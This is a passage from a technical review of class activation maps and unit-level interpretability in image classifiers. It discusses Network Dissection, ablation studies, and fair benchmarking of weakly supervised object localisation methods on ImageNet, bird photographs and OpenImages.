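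Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off responses to smooth areas as depth increases. Depth did help, as the untrained ResNet was right for 42.1% of ImageNet photographs with one block of layers per stage and 50.0% with about twice the usual number of blocks. The role of ReLUs is less clear. Replacing them with a sigmoid reduced the figure only to 45.5% on ImageNet, but to 22.6% on birds. Softplus, a smooth function similar to ReLU that never reaches zero, did better than ReLU on both. The network therefore doesn't need to switch responses off completely, although a function that suppresses negative inputs and lets positive ones grow seems to help.

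The whole-photograph box is also a weak baseline. A smaller centred box would be fairer, because ImageNet subjects tend to be near the middle. Deep networks usually pad the edges of their grids with zeros, which could make responses at the borders differ from those at the centre even without any object. Cao and Wu show example maps that highlight several objects in one photograph, which a central bias cannot easily explain, but they don't measure how much of the score this bias accounts for.

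Cao and Wu's box rule may also make training look less useful than it is. They reported 52.9% for CAM on a trained ResNet-50, while Oh and Noh reported 60.8%. The two studies may have drawn and scored boxes differently, but a trained network can clearly do better than the table suggests.

The effect varies widely between architectures. Without training, Inception v3 reached 52.2% on ImageNet, VGG-16 reached 40.8%, barely above the score for a box around the whole photograph, and AlexNet reached 34.6%, below that score. A vision transformer reached 40.5% without training and 50.9% with it. Zhou and colleagues' trained VGG network located objects almost as well as their GoogLeNet, so a bias present before training cannot be the main reason for localization in every network.

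### Architecture and labels

Convolution preserves the positions of responses, and some architectures favour foreground objects before training. On ImageNet, the untrained ResNet's summed map improved on a box around the whole photograph by about 70% as much as the trained map did. But a summed map is the same for every class, so in a photograph of a dog and a cat, it cannot show which region supports "dog".

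Without training, ResNet-50's class activation map did worse on ImageNet than a box around the whole photograph, because random class weights combine the feature maps arbitrarily. Training raised its score by 19 points, and only training with labels can connect a region to the name of a class. A high box score is still weak evidence of class-specific localisation when each photograph has one prominent object.

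Training changed both the features and the class weights, so Cao and Wu's comparison doesn't show which of them produced those 19 points. Training only the final layer on top of random features would help separate the two effects. If the maps then fell on the right objects, the labels would mainly serve to select among responses that the architecture already provides. Otherwise, the labels would also be needed to shape the features.

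## What individual units in a classifier respond to

A class activation map is a weighted sum of feature maps, so it can only peak where some of the units respond. Between 2014 and 2020, several groups studied these units one at a time. They collected the photographs that activate each unit, compared its feature map with outlines of objects, and switched it off to see which classes the network then recognized less accurately.

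The five researchers who introduced class activation maps had begun studying individual units a year earlier. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with the same architecture, close to AlexNet's. One had learned 1,000 object categories from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the other had learned 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs in a collection called Places. The scene network is more informative because its labels do not name the objects in a scene, so a unit that responds to beds cannot have learned to do so from a "bed" label.

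### What the scene network needs from a photograph

To find out what the scene network relied on, the researchers took photographs that it classified correctly and removed one region at a time, always choosing the region whose removal least lowered the score for the correct class. They stopped when the network got the class wrong. In photographs where people had outlined every object, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries. Removing a large region changes more of the image, but size alone doesn't seem to explain which objects remained, because walls are large and were usually removed.

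They then measured how much of the image each unit uses. For the photographs that activated a unit most strongly, they covered an 11 × 11 pixel patch at each of about 5,000 positions and recorded how the unit's response changed. In the last pooling layer of the scene network, the region that affected a unit's response was about 72 pixels across on average, although the architecture allows up to 195. In the first pooling layer, the two figures were nearly equal, at 17.8 and 19 pixels.

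A deep unit therefore depends mainly on about a seventh of the area that could affect it, so the cause of a peak in a feature map usually lies fairly close to the peak. However, the measurement covers only the photographs that excite a unit most, and hiding a small patch cannot reveal that a unit depends on a large area if the unit still responds with a few pixels missing.

### Naming the units

For each unit, paid workers looked at the 60 photographs that activated it most, each cut down to the active region. They named the common theme, marked the photographs that did not fit, and classified the theme as a colour, texture, surface, part, object or scene. A unit's precision is the share of the 60 photographs that fit its theme. In each layer, about 60% of units had a precision above 75%.

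Units in the early layers responded mostly to colours and simple patterns, while units that responded to objects became common in the last layers. The network trained on scenes had more object units than the one trained on objects. Of the 256 units in its last layer, fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a particular type of lamp. But 115 of the 256 did not detect any object. Zhou and colleagues suggested that these units had not finished learning or that they represented textures and parts, but could not tell which from their data.

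Units may have developed for these objects more because they help tell scenes apart than because they are common. To measure usefulness, the researchers found the most informative object for each scene category and counted how often each object came first. Across object classes, the correlation between this count and the number of units that detect the object was 0.84. The correlation between how often an object appears in the outlined photographs and the number of units was 0.54.

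This fits the earlier account of learning from labels, in which carpet did not come to count toward either class because it appeared equally often with dogs and cats. But the evidence comes from one network, and common objects have more chances to be useful, so the explanations based on frequency and usefulness overlap.

### Class-specific units and the "bag of words"

In their 2015 paper on class activation maps, Zhou and colleagues used the weights $w_k^c$ to rank the final units for each class. The top units for "Lakeland terrier" responded to dog faces and body fur, and those for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces. Zhou and colleagues inferred that the network learns a "bag of words", in which each word is a unit that detects something distinctive of the class. The term comes from text classification, where it refers to a method that counts the words in a document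 and ignores their order.

Global average pooling discards the positions of the responses, so the architecture itself makes them a "bag". The units behave like words only if each stands for one recognisable thing and each class depends on a few of them, which has to be tested empirically.

Ranking units by weight alone can mislead, because a large weight has little effect if the unit's responses are small. If we multiplied a unit's responses by ten and divided its weights by ten, the classifier's scores would stay the same but the unit would drop down the ranking. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) instead ranked units by weight times response, which is the amount each unit adds to the score for a particular photograph. For a photograph classified as "fishing", the leading units were ones for people, trees, rivers and water.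 In a photograph of gardening that the classifier labelled "cutting vegetables", a leading unit for tables had responded to the ground. An ordinary class activation map would have highlighted the ground but not shown that the network had mistaken it for a table.

### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed an automatic way to name units. They collected images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its responses exceed at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged each feature map to the size of the labels and marked the area above the threshold. Then they calculated the IoU between the marked area and each concept's labelled area, summing the intersection and the union over the images before dividing.

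A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best units shown reach only 0.3.

Low IoU values are partly a result of how IoU is calculated. If a concept covers 5% of the image area, a unit active on 0.5% of the area cannot exceed an IoU of 0.1, even if all of its activity falls on the concept. For that unit, an IoU of 0.04 means that 42% of its active area lies on the concept, compared with 5% by chance. But if the concept covers only 0.5% of the area, the same IoU requires just 8%. Detectors therefore vary widely in quality, and most of a detector's activity may fall outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks,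 so the counts are more useful for comparing networks than as totals.

Human raters checked the automatic labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. They agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. According to Zhou and colleagues, 114 of these descriptions named objects, 23 textures, 21 scenes, 16 parts, 12 colours and 8 materials. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of the 194 units and a human-written label for 91%.

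Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a similar method to a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the training labels did not include "aeroplane" and photographs of airfields and hangars do not always contain one.

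The training task strongly affects which detectors develop. In the 2017 studies, networks trained on scenes had a greater number of distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs developed almost no units for colours, which its input did not contain. When an ImageNet network was retrained on scenes, two of its dog units became units for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Training therefore shapes the features as well as how the final layer combines them.

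The number of units also affects how many concepts a layer detects. Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with global average pooling and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units. Accuracy fell by about half a point, but many more detectors appeared. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

### Switching units off

A unit can match a concept without affecting the prediction. Ablation tests whether a unit affects the prediction by setting its output to zero and running the network again.

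With global average pooling, removing final unit $k$ subtracts exactly $w_k^c F_k$ from the score of each class $c$, so the effect is easy to calculate. In the four-position example, removing the muzzle unit lowers the dog score from 1.5 to 0.5 and raises the cat score from 0.5 to 1. The probability of "dog" falls from 0.73 to 0.38. In networks with fully connected layers, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, only an experiment can show the effect.

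Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's preference for one class was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but also found large effects on individual classes. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, the largest change will always look large partly by chance, but the classes whose accuracy fell most matched what the units responded to.

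They also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked units using the training photographs and measured the loss of accuracy on other photographs, so that chance in the ranking would not inflate the result. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses. In the table, ski resort accuracy measures how well the classifier tells ski resorts from all other scenes, with both groups weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

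| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, whereas removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed 10% or 25% of the filters from individual layers of VGG-19 and also found that the loss of accuracy varied by class. In some layers, certain removals slightly improved overall accuracy.

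These results support half of the bag-of-words inference, because each class depends mainly on a few units. But they count against the idea that these units, the "words", are specific to a class. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest meanings were important to many classes, and that units important to one class or none matched concepts less well. Snow and trees, for example, help to identify many kinds of scene.

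### Do these units deserve to be called detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, concluded that there are none. They recorded how more than 5,000 AlexNet units responded to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, then calculated several measures of each unit's selectivity. One unit in the first fully connected layer seemed to be an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, but only by some of the measures.

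| Measure | Value for the butterfly unit |
|---|---|
| Precision: share of the 60 strongest responses that come from monarch photographs | 0.98 |
| Mean selectivity: difference between the mean response to monarchs and to everything else, divided by their sum | 0.92 |
| Share of all 1,241 monarch photographs that are among the top 60 | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness: share of monarchs above the best threshold, minus share of other photographs above it | 0.82 |
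| Share of photographs above that threshold that are not monarchs | Over 99% |

The top 60 photographs make up less than 0.01% of the set, so they are little guide to the unit's usual behaviour. The unit responded at least weakly to roughly 120,000 photographs, at most about 1% of which were of monarchs, and it did not respond at all to 72 of the monarch photographs. A unit's strongest responses can therefore be almost all to one kind of object, even though most of the photographs that activate it show something else. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect when they relaxed the threshold in Network Dissection. At the strict threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose threshold both matched the colour brown.

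The figure of over 99% depends heavily on how rare monarchs are. There were about 580 times as many other photographs, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Still, an informedness of 0.82 means that the unit stayed below the threshold for at least 82% of the other photographs. If the two groups were weighted equally, it would classify 91% correctly.

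Bau and colleagues used this kind of balanced test for their aeroplane unit, which distinguished ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the rest with 85.6% accuracy. By that standard, the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues rejected is the better detector. But if the aeroplane unit makes both kinds of error at the same rate, about 99% of the ImageNet photographs above its threshold would not be labelled as aeroplanes. Much of the dispute comes from the choice of measure, and Gale and colleagues themselves say that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology.

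Their results for buses are harder to explain away. They took units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which belonged to a bus class. The best-matching unit in a VGG-16 trained on scenes had an IoU of 0.15, and 45 of its 100 strongest responses were to bus photographs, 150 times the rate expected by chance. The best-matching unit in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had an IoU of 0.11, and none of its 100 strongest responses were to bus photographs. Its average response to buses was still about three times as high as to other photographs, so it probably responds to something that buses share with other things.

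ImageNet's labels may make these units look somewhat worse than they are. Each photograph has a single label, so if a unit that detects buses responds to a street scene labelled "traffic light", the response counts as a false alarm even if the scene contains a bus. A unit that responds to wheels would also score poorly for every class, although it detects something real.

Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers images that a computer had generated to excite each unit as strongly as possible. At least 80% of the answers said that the images shared a recognisable object, animal or place for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of output units. The 4.3% figure is far below the 194 of 256 units (76%) that raters could describe in the scene-trained AlexNet, but the tests are not equivalent, because those raters saw real photographs and could also name colours,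 textures and materials.

### Concepts spread over several units

Network Dissection compares one unit with one concept, so it misses any concept that several units represent together. Some units also respond to more than one kind of thing. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets.

A combination of units can be a good detector even if none of its members is. Suppose one unit outputs 2 for anything orange, and another outputs 2 for any pattern of black veins. Oranges activate the first unit and leaf skeletons activate the second, so neither unit alone can distinguish monarch butterflies. Their sum reaches 4 only where orange and black veins occur together, so a threshold of 3 picks out the butterfly.

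Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which replaced each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Some earlier researchers had reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures, as would be expected if networks generally spread concepts over many units.

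Zhou and colleagues repeated the test ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and found a drop in both. When they retrained the layers above the rotated units, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation, so the rotated units were about as useful for classification.

Training therefore aligns concepts with single units much more than chance would. But the test compares units only with random mixtures of them. A mixture chosen to fit a particular concept might match it better than any single unit, so many concepts may still be spread over several units.

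Class activation maps do not depend on the answer, because rotating the units and the class weights together leaves every class map unchanged. In the four-position example, we can replace the muzzle unit $f_1$ and the fur unit $f_2$ with two mixtures:

$$g_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The dog weights of 1 and 0.5 become about 1.06 and 0.35. In the muzzle cell, both mixtures have a value of about 2.83, and the weighted sum is 3 + 1 = 4. In each fur cell, the values are about 1.41 and −1.41, and the sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Both sums are the same as before, so the dog map is unchanged, even though the mixture $g_1$ responds to both muzzles and fur and can't be labeled as a detector of either. A class map can therefore peak on a butterfly even if no single unit in the network detects butterflies.

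## How accurately the maps find objects

In 2015, Zhou and colleagues tested class activation mapping on ImageNet's test photographs, using a modified GoogLeNet trained without bounding boxes. The method's top-5 localisation error was 42.9%, meaning that at least one of its five guesses was correct for about 57% of the photographs. They compared it with networks that had learned from boxes as well as labels.

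| Method | Location labels used | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet trained on boxes | Training boxes | 26.7% |
| OverFeat, another network trained on boxes | Training boxes | 29.9% |
| AlexNet trained on boxes | Training boxes | 34.2% |
| CAM with box-selection rules | Validation boxes, to choose the rules | 37.1% |
| CAM with one box per class | None in training | 42.9% |
| Gradient saliency (Simonyan and colleagues) | None in training | 46.4% |

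Zhou and colleagues emphasised that their localisation error of 37.1% was close to AlexNet's 34.2%. But localisation error includes classification mistakes, and their GoogLeNet classified better than AlexNet, with a top-5 classification error of 13.2% against 19.5% in their tests. They also relied on some location labels to reach 37.1%, because they chose the box-selection rules using validation photographs. The GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error 10.4 points lower, or 16.2 points lower than their result without those rules.

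When both methods used the original GoogLeNet, CAM's error on the validation photographs was only about one percentage point lower than gradient saliency's 50.55%. CAM had a larger advantage only with the modified network and its finer grid.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species. As with the toothbrush, they trained only a new linear classifier on top of the ImageNet features. The maps located 41.0% of the birds at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 5.5% by chance. Chance is a weak baseline because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), a map with the same bright blob at the centre of every photograph located 59.7% of the birds. The blob was scored at the best possible threshold and Zhou and colleagues' maps were not, but 41.0% is still not in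 itself evidence of accurate localisation.

Cropping each photograph to its predicted box still helped Zhou and colleagues classify the species, raising accuracy from 63.0% to 67.8%. Hand-drawn boxes raised it to 70.5%, so the rough predicted boxes provided almost two thirds of the improvement that hand-drawn ones did.

### Training networks to respond to more of the object

Critics usually complain that CAM highlights only part of an object, such as a dog's head. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers proposed at least five remedies. All of them still produce the final map with CAM, but they change the training so that the network learns to use more of the object.

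Hide-and-Seek divides each training photograph into a grid and hides a random selection of the squares. When the hidden squares cover a dog's head, the network can reduce its loss only by recognising the legs, the tail or something else in the picture. CutMix replaces part of each image with a patch from another photograph and weights the labels by area, so an image that is 70% dog photograph and 30% cat photograph is labelled 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "cat".

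Adversarial complementary learning (ACoL) deliberately erases the most distinctive part of an object. It adds a second classifier to the network. The first classifier produces a class map, and ACoL erases the feature maps wherever the class map exceeds a threshold, then passes them to the second classifier. If the first classifier relies on a dog's head, the second has to recognise the dog without it.

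ADL, an attention-based dropout layer, achieves a similar effect with only one classifier. At each training step, it randomly either erases the area where the feature maps respond most strongly or multiplies the feature maps by a map of how strongly they respond at each location. The multiplication emphasises the distinctive parts, which helps preserve classification accuracy.

Self-produced guidance (SPG) turns the network's own maps into training targets. It treats values above a high threshold as object and values below a low threshold as background, and ignores those in between. Extra branches of the network learn to predict these rough masks. This gives the network a training signal that differs between positions, without anyone drawing outlines.

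Top-1 localisation accuracy rose from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3% with ADL on bird images, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, according to the papers that proposed these methods.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Choe and colleagues doubted that the maps had improved this much. Few of the papers had tested their methods on the same combination of network and photographs. Top-1 localisation accuracy also rises when a network classifies better, even if its maps are no more accurate. Researchers had used location labels to tune each remedy's new settings, such as how much to erase, and some had compared settings on the test photographs.

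A fixed extraction threshold can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. In the four-position dog example, a 30% threshold puts the box around the muzzle alone. If a remedy raises the fur cells from 25% to 40% of the maximum, the same threshold includes them, and the box covers the whole grid. But lowering the threshold to 20% would give the same box with the original map. Choe and colleagues found this effect in real maps. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the highlighted area over more of the object, but when each method had its best threshold, their boxes were not much better than CAM's.

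To compare the methods fairly, the researchers divided each collection of photographs into three parts. They used the first, which had only image labels, for training. They used the second, which had boxes or outlines, to choose settings, and the third for the final test. The second part had only ten photographs per class for ImageNet, about five for each of the 200 bird species, and 25 per class for a new benchmark of 100 classes drawn from a collection called OpenImages.

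Every method was tried with 30 random combinations of settings on each collection and each of three networks (VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50). All methods were trained for the same number of passes through the data. In the final test, each method produced the map for the correct class, so classification mistakes did not affect the scores.

For ImageNet, Choe and colleagues calculated the share of correct boxes at the best threshold:

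$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{IoU}_n(\tau) \geq \delta\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the extraction threshold, $\delta$ is the required IoU, and the bracketed term is 1 if the box for photograph $n$ passes and 0 if it fails. Each method uses its own best threshold, but it must use the same one for all $N$ photographs. The final figure is the average over $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

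The evaluation on bird images and OpenImages compared the maps with object outlines pixel by pixel. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map highlights. Both change with the threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted, and the final measure, average precision, combines them over all thresholds.

The table gives averages over the three networks. For the remedies, it shows the difference from CAM in percentage points.

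| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Network trained on the tuning boxes or outlines | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Centred blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

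None of the five remedies beat CAM on average. Another method, GC-Net, predicts a rectangle or ellipse directly instead of producing a map. It scored 9.9 points below CAM on ImageNet.

The averages hide large differences between individual results. On birds, Hide-and-Seek improved ResNet-50 by 3.5 points but made InceptionV3 worse by 4.9. A paper that tested only ResNet-50 could have reported a clear success. Small differences in the table mean little, and some change sign with the method of measurement. When Choe and colleagues divided each map by its maximum instead of using min-max normalisation, CutMix was 0.2 points ahead of CAM. In their earlier version of the study, which used a simpler box measure, Hide-and-Seek beat CAM by 0.2 points and CutMix beat it by 0.1.

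The tuning results are further evidence against the erasing methods. ACoL, ADL and Hide-and-Seek generally did better with settings that erased less. If making the network use more than an object's most distinctive part made the maps more accurate, moderate erasing should have worked better than almost none.

Giving every method the same number of tuning trials and the same amount of training may not have been entirely fair. CAM had two settings to tune and SPG had eight, so 30 random combinations covered SPG's options much less thoroughly. ACoL, SPG and ADL also failed to train in many of the trials, especially on birds. A fixed amount of training can also disadvantage a method that learns slowly. ADL's reported top-1 localisation accuracy with VGG on birds was 52.4%, but Choe and colleagues reached only 39.2%, which they attributed to shorter training. The study therefore shows that the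 remedies offered no reliable benefit when tuning was limited, but it doesn't prove that they can never help.

Choe and colleagues suggested crediting Hide-and-Seek and ACoL with improving classification instead, because they raised average accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points. But nearly all of this gain comes from one combination, VGG on birds, where CAM's classifier did unusually badly (50.1%, against 75.9% with Hide-and-Seek and 71.8% with ACoL). Across the other eight combinations, neither method improved the average.

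CAM also did better than maps based on pixel gradients. On OpenImages, CAM scored 60.5 and the plain gradient scored 54.8. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from the photograph to black, was the best of the gradient methods at 57.5. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the photograph, scored only about 45, slightly below the centred blob.

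### What the centred blob and the few-box network show

The blob scored 50.5 with no information about the photograph, so its score measures how much of a map's score comes from the way people compose photographs. On ImageNet, CAM scored 62.4 and the blob 48.9, and the 13.5-point difference must come from the content of the images. The margins on birds and OpenImages were similar, at 14.9 and 13.8 points.

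CAM can lose even this advantage if its settings are poor. With randomly chosen settings, CAM on a ResNet-50 averaged 45.0% box accuracy on birds, below the blob's 54.4%. CAM's good result on birds therefore depended on the thousand annotated photographs that Choe and colleagues used to choose its settings.

The network that scored 72.3 learned directly from those same annotated photographs. Choe and colleagues gave it a final layer that produces a single map separating the object from the background. They trained it to match the outlines on OpenImages and to mark everything inside the box on ImageNet and the bird photographs. They used a fifth of the annotated photographs to choose its settings, then trained it on all of them.

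If someone has enough boxes to tune a weakly supervised method, training a network on those boxes is likely to work better. With ResNet-50, a network trained this way overtook CAM with one annotated photograph per class on birds (200 photographs in total) and OpenImages, and with three per class on ImageNet. It learned quickly on the birds because all 200 classes are bird species, so it learned from every example to find the same kind of object. On ImageNet, where the objects vary much more, its final lead over CAM was only 3.2 points.

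However, this network could not replace CAM for finding the evidence for a particular class, because its map is the same for every class.

### Choosing a network without boxes

People who use weakly supervised localisation may have no bounding boxes, in which case they would naturally choose the network that classifies best. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that this works badly, because it often selects a network whose maps have already deteriorated. Localisation usually peaked early in training and then declined, while classification kept improving.

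Murtaza and colleagues tried three automatic substitutes for hand-drawn boxes. Selective Search groups neighbouring areas of similar appearance and needs no training. A region proposal network (RPN) suggests boxes that may contain an object of any kind. CLIP, a model trained on millions of images with accompanying text, can produce a rough map when given the name of a class. Selective Search and the RPN suggest many boxes per photograph, so the researchers kept those that matched the peak of a trained classifier's class activation map and used the classifier's confidence to choose between them.

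The table shows the share of correct boxes at an IoU of 0.5 for CAM on ResNet-50.

| Basis for choosing the network | Basis for choosing the threshold | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True validation boxes | True validation boxes | 69.2% | 63.9% |
| Classification accuracy | True test boxes | 29.4% | 46.8% |
| RPN boxes | RPN boxes | 68.9% | 62.9% |
| CLIP boxes | CLIP boxes | 68.0% | 63.9% |
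| Selective Search boxes | True test boxes | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Selective Search boxes | Selective Search boxes | 22.8% | 45.9% |

Choosing the network with the best classification accuracy cut CAM's score on birds by more than half, even with the threshold that worked best on the test photographs. On the same measure, Choe and colleagues' blob, which is placed in the middle of every photograph without using the network, scored 59.7% on birds and 52.5% on ImageNet. The blob therefore beat CAM with the best classifier on birds.

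Even quite inaccurate boxes can be used to choose a network. Selective Search's boxes had an average IoU of only 0.40 with the true boxes on birds, but choosing with them still gave a reasonably good network. Using them to set the threshold as well did not work. A plausible reason is that comparing networks requires only a rough ranking, whereas a threshold tuned to boxes of the wrong size will produce boxes of that size.

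The successful substitutes used additional human supervision. The RPN learned from hand-drawn boxes without class names, and CLIP learned from text that people had written about images. Only Selective Search used neither, and it did not yield a usable threshold. Murtaza and colleagues therefore describe selection without any location annotation as an open problem.

Location labels can easily enter a method meant to work without them, as a recent application shows. Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, trained networks to find small drones in thermal video using labels that recorded only whether each frame contained a drone. They chose among saved versions of the network by classification accuracy, and set the detection threshold so that the map's peak exceeded it in only 5% of frames without drones. Neither step requires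 boxes, but the method produces points rather than outlines. In preliminary tests, however, they had used true boxes to decide which layer the map should come from. An earlier layer located drones better, while a later one classified frames better, so class labels alone would have favoured the wrong layer.

### Transformers, finer maps and foundation models

After 2020, vision transformers changed how accurately these methods could locate objects. Murtaza and colleagues also tested three methods that use DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The table shows the best result for each method when they used true boxes to choose both the network and the threshold.

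| Method | Network | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 64.1% |
| TS-CAM (2021) | DeiT-S | 90.2% | 66.8% |
| SCM (2022) | DeiT-S | 91.6% | 61.8% |
| SAT (2023) | DeiT-S | 92.1% | 70.1% |

On this measure, the network that Choe and colleagues trained with a few boxes averaged 92.0% on birds and 66.3% on ImageNet in the earlier version of their study. SAT matched it on birds and beat it on ImageNet, so the study's conclusion that weakly supervised methods do worse than training with a few boxes no longer holds in general. The comparison is not quite equal, because the few-box network used older architectures and might also have improved with a transformer.

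It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the methods rather than the transformer, because Murtaza and colleagues did not report plain CAM on DeiT-S. The transformer cannot be the whole explanation on ImageNet, where SCM, which also uses one, did worse than CAM on ResNet-50. SAT also depended less on bounding boxes for choosing the network. When the network was chosen by classification accuracy instead, SAT still located 66.2% of objects on ImageNet, though only 70.2% of birds, while TS-CAM fell to 6.5% on ImageNet.

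*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) improves the maps of convolutional networks without retraining the networks. It adds up the positive gradients of the class score at several layers, which gives a detailed but noisy map. It then sorts the positions in each layer's feature maps into ten groups with similar features and averages the map's values within each group. If the fur on a dog's head and back produces similar features, high values on the head raise those on the back. Groups from the early layers follow visible edges, so the final map fits the object's outline more closely.

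With a VGG-16 network on ImageNet's validation photographs, Region-CAM had a localisation accuracy of 51.7% (top-1) and 64.3% (top-5), compared with 43.6% and 54.0% for Grad-CAM and 47.2% and 58.7% for LayerCAM. Without the averaging, Region-CAM scored only 43.1% and 53.7%, so the entire improvement comes from the grouping. Like colour boundaries in the duck example, the grouping adds an assumption about what objects look like, and it can fail when part of an object looks like its background.

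Classification mistakes lower these accuracies. If the network classified as well as the VGG-16 in the original Grad-CAM study, Region-CAM's box was right for about 74% of the correctly classified photographs, compared with about 63% for Grad-CAM. This doesn't show that Region-CAM is more accurate than SAT, because SAT's 70.1% includes photographs that a network would misclassify, and these are probably harder to localise. Cai and Abhayaratne took the figures for the older methods from the original papers and did not use Choe and colleagues' protocol. But they did vary the threshold, and Region-CAM stayed ahead of the three gradient-based methods they compared it with at every threshold they tested.

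Accuracy is much lower in cluttered scenes. On COCO, Cai and Abhayaratne turned the maps into pixel-level masks and compared them with hand-drawn ones. The mean IoU over all classes was 20.2% for CAM and 36.4% for Region-CAM, even with the best threshold for each method.

Other recent work refines class activation maps with foundation models such as CLIP and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which are large models trained on broad collections of data. SAM outlines objects in an image without naming them. Because it learned from more than a billion masks on 11 million images, Cai and Abhayaratne argue that it is unsuitable for methods that claim to use only image-level labels. This objection is irrelevant to someone who only needs accurate outlines, and combining a class map with SAM may be sensible for that purpose. But the result cannot show how much a classifier learns about location from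 labels, because the outlines come from a model trained on masks. CLIP is a less clear case, since it was trained without boxes or masks but learned from text that can describe an image in more detail than a class name.

### Photographs with more than one object

ImageNet's localisation measures assume that each photograph has one correct class. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by re-annotating all 50,000 validation photographs. They found objects from more than one ImageNet class in 33.3% of the photographs. About 12% of the photographs had wrong original labels, including the 3.8% that showed no object from any of the thousand classes.

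One photograph has the label "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a mobile phone and a desk. According to Volkov and colleagues, labels typically came from the search query used to find each photograph, and often did not name the most prominent object. A network that correctly named and boxed the keyboard would get no credit for that guess.

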